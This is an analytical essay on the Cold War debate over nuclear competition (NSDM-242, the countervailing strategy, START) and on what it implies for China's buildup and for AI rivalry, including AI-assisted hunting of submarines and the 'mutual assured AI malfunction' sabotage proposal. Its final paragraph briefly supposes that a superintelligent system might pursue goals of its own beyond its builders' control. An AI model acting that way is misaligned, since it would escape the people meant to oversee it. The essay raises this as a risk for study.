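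Civilians pushed for the change. A panel named after John Foster, the Pentagon's director of research, drafted the new policy. Schlesinger signed the panel's report in July 1973, Kissinger endorsed the draft directive, and Nixon signed it as National Security Decision Memorandum 242, or NSDM-242, on 17 January 1974 (National Institute for Public Policy, 2021). It called for smaller attacks that would at first spare major Soviet cities and the national leadership's command centres, so that Moscow would have a reason to show the same restraint. Kissinger thought limited attacks would give the Soviets "excuses not to escalate".

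Sagan objects that the military did not do as it was told. In the 1980s General Lee Butler and Pentagon official Franklin Miller discovered that military planners had defined a "city" so narrowly that an attack meant to spare cities would have obliterated them anyway. Sagan concludes that military organisations had far more influence behind the scenes than Green admits.

Green accepts the facts but concludes the opposite, that military resistance made American policy less competitive. The generals liked their all-or-nothing plan, which he considers close to what Pure MAD would recommend. Civilians wanted options for fighting a war, and the military slowed them down.

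This answers the charge that generals forced competition on unwilling civilians. But Green makes the old plan look more restrained than it was. According to the working group's report, the existing guidance already emphasised "large damage-limiting attacks against Soviet nuclear forces". Under pure MAD, such attacks are pointless. Civilians and officers both wanted to target Soviet weapons, but disagreed mainly about whether to do it in stages. Sagan's evidence also matters for whether the policy could have worked, because Soviet leaders would not have noticed any restraint if American bombs had destroyed the cities anyway.

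NSDM-242 is also weak evidence that Washington wanted to undermine Soviet retaliation. White House staff separated decisions about which weapons to buy from decisions about how to use them, because the working group had left "serious ambiguities" about what to buy. An attacker who wants the enemy's leaders to negotiate also has to leave them able to control their forces.

### From Carter to START

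Carter is a harder test for Green because he came to office wanting restraint. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Doctrine* (1977) records that in March 1977 his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, asked for advice on whether to keep or cancel NSDM-242 and its limited options. Yet Narang describes the administration of only a year later as "counterforce cowboys".

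The United States had a doctrine for limited nuclear war but only part of the capability, according to a memorandum from these years published by the National Security Archive, a research institute that collects declassified documents. Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, had pointed out that officials had not carried out several of the actions in NSDM-242. The administration decided to develop the doctrine further, and Brown called his version the "countervailing strategy". According to a later memorandum to Carter, also published by the archive, Brown personally edited what became Directive 59, which was meant to replace NSDM-242.

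The Joint Chiefs took part in the discussions but do not seem to have driven them. In Mahnken's roundtable, the political scientist Jasen Castillo reports that the chiefs complained they lacked the forces for the new strategy, whose plans the scholar Janne Nolan called "even more elaborate civilian fantasies". Green reports that the Air Force would have given up nearly all its ability to destroy hardened targets to save the B-1 bomber. Carter also refused to win the chiefs' support for the second SALT treaty by promising new weapons. This is good evidence against Parochial MAD, which attributes the arms race to domestic interests. But the Senate never approved the treaty, so Carter's refusal does not prove that a president could do without the chiefs' support.

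Brown's reasons are harder to establish. He said that the M-X missile would make the Soviets spend more on protecting their silos and less on "even less benign programs", which is close to Green's point about diverting resources. But he was publicly defending an expensive missile and may not have given his real reasons. The administration also responded to its allies. At first it saw no special threat in the SS-20, a new Soviet missile aimed at Europe. According to Castillo, West Germany persuaded it otherwise.

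Cameron tests the argument on the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START), which produced a treaty in 1991. Ronald Reagan's administration did not mention stability when it first proposed the talks. It began to do so in 1982, when it needed to answer the peace movement and critics in Congress. Arms control theorists had used "strategic stability" to mean that both sides stayed vulnerable to retaliation and had little reason to strike first. Reagan's officials used the term mainly when discussing the dangers of large Soviet missiles, and played down their own increasingly accurate weapons.

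The treaty halved the Soviet force of SS-18s, the largest of these missiles, from 308 to 154. It restricted American bombers much less. Up to 150 of them counted as carrying 10 cruise missiles each, although a B-52 could carry 20, so 3,000 missiles could count as 1,500. The formal limit was 6,000 warheads, but a Soviet analysis estimated that the United States could deploy more than 8,336 and the Soviet Union 7,380. The Soviets clearly prevailed on only one of the five main issues Cameron examines, the right to keep mobile ICBMs, and even there they had to accept limits on where they could deploy them.

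American officials were frank about their aims in private. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Reagan, "We want to affect their force structure." Officials also wanted to ban Soviet mobile missiles because the United States had "no ability to effectively target" them, even though, by the traditional standard, a missile that can survive an attack makes both sides safer.

### Was the choice reasonable?

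Glaser accepts that civilian leaders supported counterforce, but in Green's evidence from the 1970s he finds strikingly few who argued for it as a way to undermine Soviet retaliation. The leaders praised American technology and the ability to hit more targets. They seldom asked how many Soviet weapons would survive, or what Moscow would do in the years before a new missile was ready.

Green replies that busy leaders deal with one decision at a time, and that the best assessments of the nuclear balance are still secret. He adds that if an official had openly endorsed undermining Soviet retaliation, somebody would have leaked it and Congress would have stopped the programme. This is partly persuasive, but Nixon and Wheeler discussed a first-strike capability with a note-taker in the room. Secrecy may explain some of the silence, but it doesn't show what the missing documents contain. Green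 makes a stronger point when he says that his theory only requires leaders to believe that a better position would influence allies and enemies. He also asks why, if Parochial MAD is right, the records contain so few complaints from presidents that the Joint Chiefs had them "over a barrel". He looked for pressure from defence companies too and found little.

Fiona Cunningham, a political scientist who studies Chinese nuclear strategy, asks how a larger or better arsenal could give Washington leverage if Soviet missiles could still destroy American cities. She finds no clear answer in what American leaders said and doubts that they had thought it through. Green answers that the peacetime benefits of competing do not require an advantage in a crisis. An enemy that fears for its future deterrent may spend more on protecting it, and allies may feel safer, even if nobody tests the nuclear balance.

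That works for diverted spending, because Moscow had to protect its missiles whether or not Washington would ever attack. It works less well for deterrence and alliances, because those benefits depend on some doubt about what the American president would do. A Soviet leader certain that the president would never strike has little reason to avoid a crisis, and an ally certain of the same thing has little reason to feel safer.

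Glaser thinks this doubt would matter little. He argues that uncertainty about the future should not affect a decision to start a crisis today, and that even with a modest ability to limit damage, the United States would face losses far greater than anything at stake. Green agrees that future uncertainty has no effect by itself, but argues that a government surprised by its rival's progress starts to wonder what else it has missed. His example is American caution in 1950 and 1951, after the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb sooner than Washington expected. He also complains that Glaser considers only deterrence and ignores the other three benefits.

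Castillo is more sympathetic. Green persuaded him, somewhat uneasily, that the United States could have limited the damage from a nuclear war. But Castillo notes that the country might still have suffered terribly, and he doubts that escaping MAD in this way would have given it much bargaining power. It could even have made a crisis more dangerous, because a state that can limit the damage may think it worthwhile to strike first, which is futile under MAD. Green accepts that bargaining power and danger would increase together, and he does not think anyone can know in advance how much superiority is enough.

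Green has shown that leaders could reasonably have wanted to compete, but not that they had no better option. He concedes in the book, in a passage Glaser quotes, that "many alternative choices were possible, or even superior".

### What did the United States gain?

Competition probably made the Soviet Union spend more on protecting its forces. Hardened silos and mobile missiles cost money that Moscow could have used elsewhere, but they also made Soviet retaliation more secure. The United States therefore gave up some of its military advantage in return for an economic one.

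Green found less evidence on alliances than his theory would suggest, with only some direct evidence that officials in the 1970s linked allied confidence to the balance of long-range weapons. European governments often cared more about the nuclear forces based in Europe, so more accurate ICBMs were an indirect way to reassure them.

MIRV may have backfired. Kieninger argues in *Diverting the Arms Race* that Nixon and Kissinger underestimated how fast the Soviet Union would develop its own MIRVs, and that their decision was self-defeating because it damaged the relations they wanted to improve. American officials preparing to defend the first SALT agreements expected critics to say that the Soviets could catch up in MIRV while the United States could not catch up in numbers (*Special SALT Briefing Notes*, 1972).

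In military terms, Kieninger's verdict seems too harsh. The Soviet Union deployed its first ICBM with MIRVs in 1974, four years after the United States, and had trouble making the warheads accurate enough to destroy silos. By 1980 it kept about 75 per cent of its strategic warheads on ICBMs, the weapons most exposed to a MIRV attack, while the United States kept 24 per cent of its warheads on them. Kieninger has a stronger case about politics, because Washington's exaggerated fear for its own ICBMs helped turn American opinion against the second SALT treaty.

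The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, did not think he was giving up much in START, although the treaty looks like the best example of a political concession because Moscow gave way on most of what it had asked for. He told colleagues in 1987 that the United States would not attack because it "would receive an unacceptable retaliatory strike", and that counting every rifle would make it impossible to build socialism. He wanted to end the arms race so he could reform the economy, and by 1991 he also needed Western money.

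American counterforce influenced some of the people around Gorbachev. Experts in the Soviet foreign ministry supported the concessions because they thought the big silo-based missiles were becoming too easy to destroy, and they wanted to rely more on submarines, bombers and mobile missiles. Gorbachev himself reasoned more like Jervis than like Green. He was willing to let the Americans have their advantage because he did not believe it had any value.

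## What the history implies for China's arsenal and for AI competition

For decades Chinese leaders acted as if they agreed with Gorbachev that a nuclear advantage was worthless. They kept a small arsenal, planned to use it only in retaliation and never tried to match their rivals. This makes China an obvious test of Green's theory beyond the two superpowers. In the roundtable by Talmadge and colleagues, Cunningham suggests that a book on Chinese nuclear strategy would be called *The Revolution that Succeeded*. Green finds China's behavior puzzling and admits that his theory "cannot explain the case."

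He is more confident about the present. He wrote in 2021 that his theories could easily explain China's push for a larger and more survivable arsenal. He added that his theory would "be falsified with respect to China" if Beijing stopped well short of an assured destruction capability, as he thought most China specialists expected it to.

### How far has China gone?

China had about 290 warheads in 2019, most of them on missiles that could not reach the continental United States (Zhang 2026, *China's Nuclear Buildup*). A July 2026 estimate put the total at about 620 (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues 2026, *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*). Since 2020 China has built some 320 silos for ICBMs. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda 2026) estimates that China now has more ICBM launchers than either Russia or the United States, but that perhaps only 34 of its warheads are with operational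 forces and the rest are in storage.

The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. To reach that number, China would have to add 75 to 95 a year, and Kristensen and Korda think it added about 20 in 2025. The Pentagon has left an older projection of 1,500 by 2035 out of its reports since 2023. *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider 2026) takes a more alarmed view and quotes an American general who said China had "outpaced every previous estimate that we’ve made". But American forecasts have also been far too high. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994, a number China still has not reached.

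Kristensen and colleagues see no evidence that China is heading for parity, since even 1,500 warheads would be less than half the American stockpile. But Green's test requires only that China be able to destroy American society after an American attack, and he does not say how many warheads that takes. The result depends heavily on that number, as the illustrative figures below show. They use the same 1 − *R*/*N* calculation as the earlier example of the superpowers' arsenals.

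| Chinese warheads | Share to destroy if 20 are enough for retaliation | Share to destroy if 200 are needed |
|---|---|---|
| 290 (2019) | 93% | 31% |
| 620 (2026) | 97% | 68% |
| 1,000 (projected for 2030) | 98% | 80% |

The table overstates China's nuclear strength, because it treats every warhead as ready to fire and able to reach the United States. Even on those assumptions, a Chinese arsenal that levelled off at 1,000 warheads would pass Green's test if 20 surviving warheads are enough, but might fail it if 200 are needed. Mao Zedong would have chosen a low threshold. He told the Soviet ambassador in 1958 that four hydrogen bombs could completely destroy a country like West Germany.

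China's supply of bomb material may be a better guide to where its buildup will stop than the yearly warhead count. Kristensen and colleagues think existing stocks could support about 1,000 warheads, but adding more than 1,000 by 2035 would require new production. Zhang considers this a weaker constraint than many analysts assume.

### Why is China building?

Zhang argues, mainly from Chinese sources, that China has always sized its nuclear force against its main adversary. In the 1980s that was the Soviet Union. Once China could strike back at Soviet cities, it stopped building weapons and making bomb material, even though it could barely retaliate against the United States, which was then almost an ally. During the 2010s Chinese leaders began to treat Washington as the chief threat and feared that American counterforce and missile defences could leave them unable to retaliate.

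This solves part of Green's puzzle, since China had little reason to arm against the United States, a near-ally. But China also stopped building early against the Soviet Union, an enemy it had fought on the border in 1969, and Jervis would have recommended that restraint. China's current build-up doesn't clearly favour either side of the debate, because Green and Glaser both expect a state to respond when its deterrent is in danger.

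Another account of China's motives fits Green's argument better. According to Semafor's *China’s nuclear thinking has shifted*, the nuclear expert Tong Zhao thinks Beijing expanded its arsenal largely because it believed that perceived weakness was inviting American assertiveness, and that it wanted to undermine "US confidence in its overall dominance". A government with that aim believes the nuclear balance has political effects in peacetime, which is Green's central claim. But Zhao also says that many top Chinese officials and experts know little about the strategy, so the evidence about motives is limited.

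Cunningham thinks the United States may be the real exception to the theory of the nuclear revolution. If other countries compete only because Washington threatens their ability to retaliate, their behaviour may be less of a problem for the theory. Green answers that the theory also requires the stronger state to stop competing once there is a stalemate. American behaviour may therefore be a better test than Chinese behaviour. If Washington still spends heavily on counterforce and missile defence once China can reliably destroy American society, the 1970s will look less like an aberration. Until China can do that, a defender of the theory can say that there is no stalemate yet.

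### Using AI to find hidden weapons

Zhang expects the size of China's arsenal to depend heavily on American counterforce and missile defences, and AI might improve both. In their historical work, Long and Green write about microphones, cable taps and satellites, and draw no conclusions about AI. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, connect this history to AI in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity.

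Winter-Levy cites Long and Green to show that a state can be slow to protect its forces. He says the Soviet navy was vulnerable between the 1960s and the 1980s, though "never to the extent that you could pull off a splendid first strike" (a disarming one). Green also thinks the United States never escaped the nuclear stalemate.

AI might give an attacker a new opportunity by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite radar to track submarines. To find mobile missiles on land, it could sort through images and intercepted messages much faster than human analysts, which might shrink by orders of magnitude the area an attacker has to bombard to destroy one. Winter-Levy is least certain about AI-assisted hacking of command networks, which might delay retaliation long enough for other attacks to succeed.

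Winter-Levy and Lalwani still expect deterrence to survive, because the defender has cheap ways to respond. A navy can play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. An army can hang netting over roads, build decoy launchers and drive the real ones faster. The attacker has to defeat all these measures at once and cannot rehearse. Lalwani cites Edward Geist, a scholar at RAND, who argues that AI could also help the defender by making deception more effective. Winter-Levy says Geist thinks some detection problems may require too much computation even for extremely advanced AI, though Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far himself.

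Their confidence depends on timing. If AI improves an attacker's abilities faster than the defender can adapt, the defender will be dangerously vulnerable for a time. The defender may not notice, because satellites can't photograph an improvement in the software that analyses existing intelligence, whereas thousands of new sensors in the ocean would be much easier to see. The Cold War history is most worrying on this point, since a cable tap is useful only while the other side keeps using the cable. A government can take precautions against a method it does not know about, but it cannot tell whether they are working.

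AI might also weaken Glaser's reassurance that Soviet submarines and ICBMs were vulnerable at different times. None of these authors makes this argument, but a single system that searched for both submarines and mobile launchers could expose them in the same year. But the defender would then have only one system to deceive, and a successful deception might hide both forces.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect the countermeasures to do harm even if they work. Governments would build more warheads and decoys and grow more hostile to each other. Preparing to launch faster makes accidents more likely, and a government that fears for its command network may let junior officers decide when to fire. This is close to the world Green describes, in which the stalemate survives and the competition continues, though Green puts more emphasis than they do on what a state can gain from competing and less on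 the danger.

On the old disagreement about partial success, Winter-Levy says that most academics still side with Jervis, while American policy has long assumed that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. He calls this a political question that technology cannot settle.

### Could a large AI lead make a disarming strike feasible?

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks the barriers to a disarming strike are mainly financial. An attacker has to keep the enemy from launching on warning, destroy its silos, submarines and mobile launchers, and shoot down any missiles that survive. The attacker's leaders also have to overcome their moral reluctance to use nuclear weapons. Pimpale argues that AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s.

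The leading country could then afford huge numbers of satellites, underwater drones to follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. Some satellites would use radar to look for the wakes of moving submarines. Others would use lasers to find submarines down to about 200 metres, even stationary ones, but only in clear weather. More accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads, which might reduce the death toll from millions to tens of thousands and make leaders less reluctant to attack.

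Pimpale gives the example of a missile that costs $1 million. The defence loses the race if the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million and wins if the interceptor costs $100,000, but going from the first price to the second requires a hundredfold fall. The tenfold fall he predicts would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, and the two sides would break even.

His cost figures also make a tenfold fall look difficult. At the two rocket companies he examines, research and development accounts for 28 to 48 per cent of spending, administration and sales for 21 to 22 per cent, and making and launching the products for the remaining 31 to 51 per cent. If AI made the first two free, total costs would fall only to between a third and a half of their present level. To reach a tenth, the companies would also have to cut production and launch costs by about 70 to 80 per cent.

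Pimpale has a partial answer. A star tracker, which measures which way a satellite is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Much of the price of bought components therefore also pays for research and testing. This could raise the savings well above threefold, but the star tracker is only one example, and the rival could respond with cheap decoys.

A country that falls behind in AI could build more weapons, sabotage the leader's AI or negotiate. Pimpale doubts that the leader would sign a treaty from which only the weaker side gained. In SALT, however, Washington accepted limits on numbers that left it free to improve its technology. An AI leader might likewise accept a cap on warheads or satellites while refusing any limit on the software that made them more effective.

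The political scientist James Fearon is more confident that the stalemate will last. In Perry World House's essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people, will not end mutual nuclear vulnerability. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report his view that even a superhuman system would struggle to overcome the available countermeasures. They add that an unjustified fear of a first strike could still make governments quicker to fire in a crisis.

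Pimpale similarly argues that even before anyone has built the satellites and interceptors, governments that expect to lose their deterrent may enlarge their arsenals, rely more on launch on warning and target each other's chip industries. This part of his argument does not depend on his cost estimates. Green's Soviet evidence supports it, since Moscow spent heavily to protect its forces while it could still retaliate.

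### Deterring AI projects by sabotage

If the superpowers kept seeking a nuclear advantage when each could destroy the other, as Green argues, rivals might also keep seeking an advantage in AI despite being able to hurt each other. Long and Green do not draw this analogy, and it needs separate support.

A 2025 proposal for "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), a form of deterrence resembling MAD, is a good test of how this history applies to AI. AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang describe it in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). If one state tried to dominate the others by building superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists possible methods, from cyberattacks and corrupting a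 rival's models to destroying data centres. According to *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, each government would also limit AI development at home.

In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that such deterrence would slow both sides down. Whether it did would depend on how clearly each side could see the other's progress. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that observing this progress is harder than the proposal assumes. Rendall and his co-authors point out that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles. Even with missiles, American intelligence badly misjudged the accuracy of Soviet warheads and the strength of Soviet silos.

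Governments would also have to agree on when to act. A RAND researcher argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that there is no obvious point at which to launch an attack, and that intelligence about a rival's progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify a war. An AI project may cross the important threshold during an ordinary week of training, which could be harder to recognize than a nuclear attack.

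Sabotage might not stay possible either. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* holds that the arrangement is stable only if each side can monitor and sabotage the other's project well enough, and that governments could improve both abilities. But each government could get better at hiding and protecting its own project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became very hard to sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain, a situation they call dangerously unstable.

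That threat may not be believable. Nuclear deterrence weakens MAIM, because a secure second-strike force deters attacks on a country's data centres as well as its cities. The RAND researcher says neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research. But they think a government might take the risk, as Washington did in the Cuban missile crisis, if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly.

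If Green is right about the Cold War, governments would probably still compete under MAIM. Each would harden its own data centres, look for ways into its rival's and keep improving its AI. In the Perry World House collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is the long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, and that getting through it faster could make the world more stable. The Cold War gives some reason to doubt this, because the superpowers knew by the 1970s that each could destroy the other and still went on competing.

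### Where the analogy breaks down

In one way, there is stronger reason to expect a race in AI than in nuclear weapons. Jervis could call extra warheads useless because their only purpose was to deter or fight a nuclear war. A better AI model can earn money, write software and speed up research whether or not anyone builds superintelligence, so even governments that respected a ban on superintelligence would have good reason to race up to the limit.

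The cheap protective measures that strengthen a nuclear stalemate would weaken MAIM. When a country hides its missiles under the sea, its rival can relax a little, because neither side has to fire quickly for fear of losing its weapons. Hiding an AI project, however, takes away the rival's ability to stop it and gives the rival a reason to attack early.

The decision-makers are different too. Green found little sign that defence companies pushed presidents into the arms race of the 1970s. This is almost no evidence about AI, where private companies build the leading systems and profit from staying ahead. Even if Parochial MAD is wrong about the Cold War, a similar theory could be right about AI.

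Past arms races carried the risk that a rival would win or that a war would start. The most important difference with AI, which Rendall and his co-authors describe, is the added risk that people lose control of what they build. The pressure to finish first could also make developers less careful about safety. Green's argument that a country can gain from competition assumes that the United States controls whatever gives it an advantage. Unlike a more accurate missile, a superintelligent system might have goals of its own, in which case the country that built it would not necessarily have gained anything.
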